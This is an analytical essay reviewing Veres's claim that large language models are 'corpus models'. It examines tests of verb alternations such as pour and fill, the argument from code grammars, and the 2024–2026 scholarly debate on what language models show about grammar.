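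Veres and Sampson stress that even BERT, with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), beat GPT-3 with 175 billion, but their scores don't support this. BERT-base was ahead of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) on verbs like *fill*, barely ahead on verbs like *pour* and behind on solids. Over the three types, both average between 0.11 and 0.12. ELECTRA-large did beat GPT-3 easily, but the two models differ in their original training, their fine-tuning and how Veres and Sampson tested them.

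The argument needs a model that learned only from raw text, but GPT-3 was probably trained on labelled data too. Veres and Sampson describe text-davinci-002 as designed to follow instructions, and Lan and colleagues report that the next version, text-davinci-003, had supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples with the desired answers. OpenAI very likely did the same with text-davinci-002. Those examples need not have included many judgements of grammar, so GPT-3 may still have had much less negative evidence than ELECTRA.

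The comparison with people is also uncertain, because the models gave yes-or-no answers while people rated sentences from one to six. Veres and Sampson correlated the human ratings with a list of ones and zeros. Someone who rated good sentences 4, 5 or 6 equally often, and bad ones 1, 2 or 3 equally often, would separate them perfectly but score only 0.88, because the spread within each group lowers the correlation. The scoring may therefore explain part of ELECTRA-large's advantage.

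Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical may also hide what it has learned. A model could assign "pour the glass with water" a far lower probability than "pour water into the glass" and still accept both when asked. Veres and Sampson's conversation with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT suggests something similar. They asked whether "Amy poured the glass with water" was grammatically correct. ChatGPT answered yes, but added that "poured water into the glass" or "filled the glass with water" would sound more natural. They then asked about "Amy cleaned the glass with water", which is grammatical, and repeated the first question. This time ChatGPT replied that "the glass with water" was the thing Amy poured, as if the sentence were about a glass that had water in it.

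Veres and Sampson rightly saw this as a naive mistake about sentence structure. But ChatGPT had also suggested the correct pattern for *pour* both times. One conversation can't show how much it had learned, especially since the second answer may have depended on the question asked in between.

### What later tests found

Other researchers examined the models' internal representations instead of their judgments of sentences. *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings* (2018), which Veres and Sampson discuss, covered 515 verbs and found that older word embeddings were poor at predicting which verbs allow the *into* pattern. Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with BERT and its successors in *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*. They left the models unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the numbers the models produced.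 For individual verbs, the Matthews correlation on the *into* pattern rose from 0.25 to 0.97.

That figure is probably too high. Yi and colleagues computed each verb's numbers from acceptable sentences that contained it, so *pour* never appeared in the *with* pattern and the classifier could get the answer from the context. Their test on whole sentences, both acceptable and unacceptable, avoids this problem. BERT scored 0.63 on the locative and ELECTRA scored 0.83. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, so Veres and Sampson could still reply that it had found a shortcut.

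Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, used only grammatical sentences. They taught three models in the BERT family an invented noun, *thax*, from 12 sentences such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door". The models then had to choose between *thax* and another invented noun in new sentences, including "I sprayed the door with the thax". The models were right 81 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so they had learned how the two patterns correspond. They did much worse with an invented verb, often relying on word order. All the familiar verbs in the test can appear in both patterns, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models had learned that *pour* cannot.

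In the most direct test, *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (May 2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu measured how improbable each pattern was under 14 models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used surprisal, which for a word w is −log₂ P(w | the words before it), averaged over the sentence. For verbs like *donate*, the unusual pattern ("donated the library the books") had a surprisal 2.41 bits per word higher than the usual one in LLaMA-2 7B, one of the models, which makes each word about five times less probable on average. For verbs like *give*, which allow both patterns, the difference was only 0.33 bits. Across 80 such verbs, the differences correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences.

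Among models without fine-tuning, larger ones also did better, contrary to what Veres and Sampson had inferred from GPT-3. In one family of models, the correlation with people's preferences rose from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion.

The locative results were weaker. The gap between restricted and freely alternating verbs was 1.42 standard deviations, compared with 2.87 for verbs like *donate* and *give*. Guo and colleagues tested only 20 locative verbs and had no human ratings for them individually. They classified the verbs by how often each pattern occurs in a large body of text, so the result shows that models follow frequency, but not how closely they match people on *pour* and *fill*. The newest models in the study were also about two years old by then. Stronger ones can give reliable judgments on some other constructions. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and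 Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was right on every English test of two such constructions, but only 29 per cent of the time on a third in Norwegian.

Guo and colleagues also tried to separate pre-emption from entrenchment. They compared verbs of similar frequency and found a much larger effect when one competing pattern dominated (2.36 bits) than when none did (0.91). They then fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on ordinary, unlabelled sentences. Tripling the usual pattern for ten verbs widened the gap by 0.73 bits, while tripling the unusual one narrowed it by only 0.29. Pre-emption predicts this result, though they concede that the original training had already favoured the usual pattern.

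A model could also learn in ways other than counting missing patterns. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) examines verbs that appeared in only one of the two *give* patterns during training. Some of these verbs allow the other pattern in real English, and the models were somewhat sensitive to which ones. The missing pattern was equally absent for all these verbs, so the models must have used other clues. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) traces such clues for 15 grammatical phenomena by removing the 60,000 sentences that had most helped a model with each phenomenon without being direct examples of it, then retraining the model. In all 15 cases, accuracy fell further than when a matched random set was removed.

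These findings are stronger evidence against Veres's claim that text lacks the necessary information than against Pinker's account. The clues may well be clues to meaning. If verbs of force and verbs of gravity appear in different contexts, a model could learn something like Pinker's classes from text. Guo and colleagues accept that their results fit both this reading and pre-emption.

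## Why does he call large language models corpus models?

Results that depend on a model's mistakes, like those on *pour* and *fill*, may not hold for the next model. In *Language Models are not Models of Language*, Veres (2021) accepted that models succeed at language tasks but argued that their success is no evidence either way about whether natural language has a grammar. He posted the paper in December 2021, and the peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Access* published a revised version in 2022.

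Veres was replying to people who saw neural networks as a defeat for rules. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of these networks, said in his Turing Award speech that machine translation "was the final nail in the coffin of symbolic AI". Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to symbols, as a generative grammar does. Veres expected his reply to outlast attempts to prove that networks cannot do something. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved such limits for the networks of the 1960s, and engineers later built networks without those limits.

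### The argument from computer code

Veres assumes the view he opposes and derives a false conclusion from it:

1. Neural networks succeed at language tasks, although nobody gives them the rules of a grammar.
2. Assume that this success shows that natural language has no generative grammar.
3. Neural networks also write well-formed computer code, although nobody gives them the rules of the programming language.
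4. Unless there is a relevant difference between the two cases, this success shows that programming languages have no generative grammar.
5. But programming languages do have one, because people wrote it.
6. The assumption in premise 2 is therefore false.

Premise 5 is secure. By Veres's account, John Backus of IBM took inspiration from Chomsky's rewrite rules when he devised a notation for defining programming languages, now called Backus-Naur form. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, rejects code that breaks the rules. Two rules are enough to define one small part of such a language, the nesting of brackets:

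- S → ( S )
- S →

Applying the first rule twice and then the second turns S into (S), then ((S)), then ((())). No series of steps produces ((), which is missing a bracket, so a compiler with this grammar would reject it.

### How well did models write code?

Premise 3 rested on recent results from APPS, a test in which models had to write programs from descriptions in English. Veres reports that GPT-Neo, a freely available model with 2.7 billion parameters, made syntax errors in about 3 per cent of its solutions to the introductory problems. But even the best model wrote programs that passed every check for only 3.9 per cent of these problems, and for none of the hardest ones.

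The faulty programs often solved part of the problem. Codex, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 for code, had to write a program that recognises prime numbers. One attempt divided a number n by every number from 2 to n − 1 and returned "true" if none of them divided it exactly. This works for 7 but wrongly returns "true" for 1, because there are no numbers to divide by.

In a third set of tests, a model with 137 billion parameters had to predict what a program would output. In one comparison, it was correct 8.6 per cent of the time when it was given the program, and 10.2 per cent when it was given only an example input and its output. Veres concluded that the models' knowledge of semantics, or what code does, was "either absent or very limited".

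The line between syntax and semantics is less clear than he suggests. In one case, a network writing LaTeX, a typesetting language, opened a block as a proof but closed it as a lemma. He classes this mistake as semantic, but LaTeX reports it as an error, much as a compiler reports unmatched brackets.

His verdict on semantics is also out of date. Veres pointed out that readers can supply the meaning that a model's prose lacks, but that they can't do this for code, because running it shows whether it works. Some tests run each program a model writes and check the results. He reports that on one of these, with a single attempt at each problem, a version of GPT-3 without extra training on code solved none, while Codex solved 28.8 per cent. Later models do far better on such tests, so by his standard they can now deal with semantics as well.

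This progress strengthens his main argument, because the evidence for premise 3 is far better than it was in 2021 and programming languages still have grammars. But it counts against his description of the models as "universal mimics", which he used in *A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language* (Veres, 2022) to sum up their success with code.

### What does the argument rule out?

The argument counters the claim that success without explicit rules proves that there are no rules. It doesn't prove that natural language has a generative grammar, and Veres accepts in the précis that this is "merely a hypothesis".

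An opponent could use this difference to attack premise 4. We know Python's grammar because its developers publish it, so no neural network could make us doubt it. Linguists have to infer the grammar of English from what speakers say and accept. They inferred it partly because nothing simpler seemed able to explain what speakers do. If a network without a grammar could explain the same behaviour, that reason would be weaker, even if English did have a grammar. Veres therefore defeats the claim that neural networks refute grammar, but not the weaker claim that they leave us with less reason to believe in it.

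He could answer that a network reproduces what speakers do without explaining it. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, supports this answer with a thought experiment, although he does not cite Veres. A perfect replica of someone's brain could do everything with language that the person does. It would be a masterpiece of engineering but not a theory of language, because it would not explain why some sentences are possible and others are not.

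### Eliminative and implementational networks

Veres addresses whether it would matter if a network had implicitly learned the grammar by using a distinction that Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince drew in 1988. In an implementational network, the computations correspond to the symbols and steps of a rule system. In an eliminative network they do not, and a description in terms of rules is at best a useful approximation.

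Veres cites a network that learned strings of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. The bracket grammar above produces the same pattern, with opening brackets for *a* and closing brackets for *b*. Some of the network's units acted as counters, so one can identify the part that tracks the number. An eliminative network might classify new strings by their resemblance to those in its training data, with no part that counts.

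In 2021 he argued that modern networks are eliminative. In a symbolic system, a rule that takes "P and Q" to "P" works for any P and Q because it depends only on the form of the expression. A network, he wrote, makes the same step because its parameters match associations in its training data. He also cited a mathematical proof about transformers in which the word *I* must have different embeddings in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", so that what a word contributes depends on the whole sentence. The proof is weak evidence for his argument because it shows that transformers can approximate a very wide range of functions, not how a trained model processes a sentence. Even if the embedding of *I* changes with context, some of the information in it may stay the same.

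The précis has a better version of the argument, because it covers both kinds of network. If a network learns the grammar, it is implementational, and its success is compatible with the existence of grammar. If it only extrapolates from statistical patterns, it can imitate a language that has rules without having learned them. Its success with English would not show that English lacks rules, since it succeeds in the same way with Python, which has rules.

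However, Veres's opponents can also use the case of extrapolation. If a system without rules can produce code that looks rule-governed, regular behaviour in people is not enough to show that they follow rules. Linguists would need other evidence, such as how people learn, how they process sentences or how they judge sentences they have never heard.

He also dismisses implementational networks too quickly. In 2021 he called them "theoretically uninteresting", because they would be compatible with the grammars that linguists already have. In the précis, he allows that they would be interesting for learning rules without explicit instruction. But that kind of learning is what linguists dispute when they argue about the poverty of the stimulus. If a network with no built-in knowledge of language learned a grammar from text, this would show that not every learner needs such knowledge, even if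 children do.

Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, gives another reason for interest. He thinks the success of some models supports several ideas from generative linguistics, and he distinguishes an adult's grammar from the device a child uses to acquire it. Veres's argument is about trained networks, which correspond to the adult. The design of a network before training might still tell us something about what a learner needs. Müller says that language models do not refute Chomsky's theories, because the models differ from brains in many ways, but that their success makes it more plausible that people are born without knowledge specific to language.

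### The 2026 debate among linguists

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald started a debate on these questions with an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* on what language models can offer linguistics, which drew 25 commentaries. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call the models "useless for linguistics" because they calculate probabilities over strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that a system trained on strings can still learn hierarchical structure, just as people who learn language from sound represent more than patterns of sound. Neither paper cites Veres.

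Veres can accept this reply because his argument allows that a network might learn a grammar, but Bolhuis and colleagues cannot. Their argument, unlike his, also depends on the disputed claim that models learn impossible languages, which break the rules that all human languages share, as easily as real ones. Futrell, Mahowald and three co-authors had found in 2024 that a model learned English more easily than every impossible variant they tried. Bolhuis and colleagues object that the hardest variant had its words shuffled at random and so was not a language. They also cite later studies in which models did as well on reversed English as on normal English.

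Participants in the debate also disagree about how much an implementational network would matter. In *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), one of the commentaries, McCoy argues that language models and generative theories are more compatible than they appear. Futrell and Mahowald agree that models could turn out to contain the structures that generative linguists propose. Veres called such a result uninteresting, but they would call it "a striking victory for generativism", because a learner with few built-in assumptions would have arrived at the same structures as the linguists. They regard it as unproven, and they credit the models' success so far to a rival tradition that explains language through patterns of use.

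### The case for a new name

Veres's proposal to say "corpus model" doesn't follow from the argument about code, because a network could be uninformative about grammar and still model more than its training texts. He calls "corpus model" a "working term" in the abstract of the 2022 paper.

He starts from the fact that training data affects performance. GPT-3's developers found that raw text from the web gave poorer results than a filtered version, which they made partly by comparing the text with books. Since the choice of texts changes the model, Veres concludes that it models the texts and "not language per se". That inference is too quick. An opinion poll also depends on who answers it, and a bad sample gives a bad result, but the poll still estimates what the whole population thinks. Ladyman and Nefdt make a similar reply to Veres in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*.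 They treat a corpus as a sample of everything people say and write, and they argue that a model represents this larger body of language to the extent that it predicts texts outside its corpus.

His objection to filtering is stronger. The developers of one large training collection, the Pile, use the phrase "high quality" 33 times without defining it, and others judge web pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. Veres points out that Wikipedia consists of edited, mostly grammatical sentences. He contrasts this with the view of the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who criticised Chomsky for ignoring the noisy language that people actually use. Anyone who agrees with Norvig has no reason to throw noisy language away, and doing so may be "smuggling grammaticality in by the back door".

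The charge of inconsistency is fair, but Veres does not measure how much grammar the filters introduce. The filters also remove repeated lines, stray characters and standard text found on thousands of pages, which have little to do with grammar. One could test the charge by training two models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text and comparing their judgements of the same sentences.

His last reason concerns bias. "Natural language is not biased. What people say or write can be biased", Veres writes. People may be surprised that a language model is biased, but they should expect a model of particular texts to be biased, and different texts to produce different biases. This is useful advice whatever one thinks language is, but it supports the name only if language is separate from what people say and write. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) takes the opposite view, following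 the linguist Mańczak, for whom language is the totality of texts. On that view, a corpus differs from a language only in size.

In *Modelling Language*, Grindrod (2024) responds to Veres by name and argues that language models can serve as scientific models of a public language (the conventions a community shares), even if we learn little from them about the knowledge in a speaker's head. Conventions depend on what many people do, so a record of many people's usage is a good place to find them.

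Grindrod objects that a perfect model of a corpus would reproduce it word for word, which engineers call overfitting and try to prevent. The objection does not apply to Veres's view, because he writes that the models capture "intricate statistical generalisations in the training corpus", not that they copy it. A line drawn through points on a graph is also a model of those points, though it summarises them without reproducing each one.

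Grindrod's point about how developers choose between models is better. The developers of RoBERTa dropped one of BERT's training tasks, deciding whether one sentence followed another, because it lowered scores on comprehension tests. So the corpus isn't the only thing that shapes a model. But the tests Grindrod describes include CoLA, whose sentences are labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Veres could reply that developers who select models this way bring in information about grammaticality from outside the corpus.

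Ladyman and Nefdt set aside the argument about code, which they mistake for one about the code that networks are made of. They accept that language models are good models of corpora, but say that the models can also capture regularities of language. They compare them to Kepler's account of the planets, which predicted orbits well without a theory of the forces behind them. This comparison separates two claims that Veres's title conflates. He has good grounds for saying that a language model is not a theory of language, since it does not explain why a sentence is grammatical. But it can still be a model of language in the way that Kepler's account is a model of the solar system.

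### Does the name fit current systems?

Reinforcement learning makes the name harder to defend. In this training, a system's answers receive scores, and the training process adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from automatic tests. Suppose a system writes the faulty program for prime numbers, and the program gets a low score when tested on the number 1. Training will make that program less likely because of what it does, even if it is the most common version in the texts the system first learned from.

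Ladyman and Nefdt raise this objection about training with human feedback, and they add that some systems can look things up online. Later training can have a large effect. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Lupyan recalls that the public cared little about GPT-3 but was amazed by ChatGPT, its fine-tuned version. Futrell and Mahowald think the field has largely left behind models trained only on text.

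The system wrote the scored answers itself, and the scores decide which of them have influence. Veres could still call these answers a second corpus, but "corpus model" would then no longer mean a model that reflects what people have written. The term suits GPT-Neo and the original GPT-3, which Veres was writing about, much better than the systems of 2026. These still begin with a corpus, so his advice to look for the source of a bias in the texts remains sound, but the source may now also lie in what the later training rewarded.
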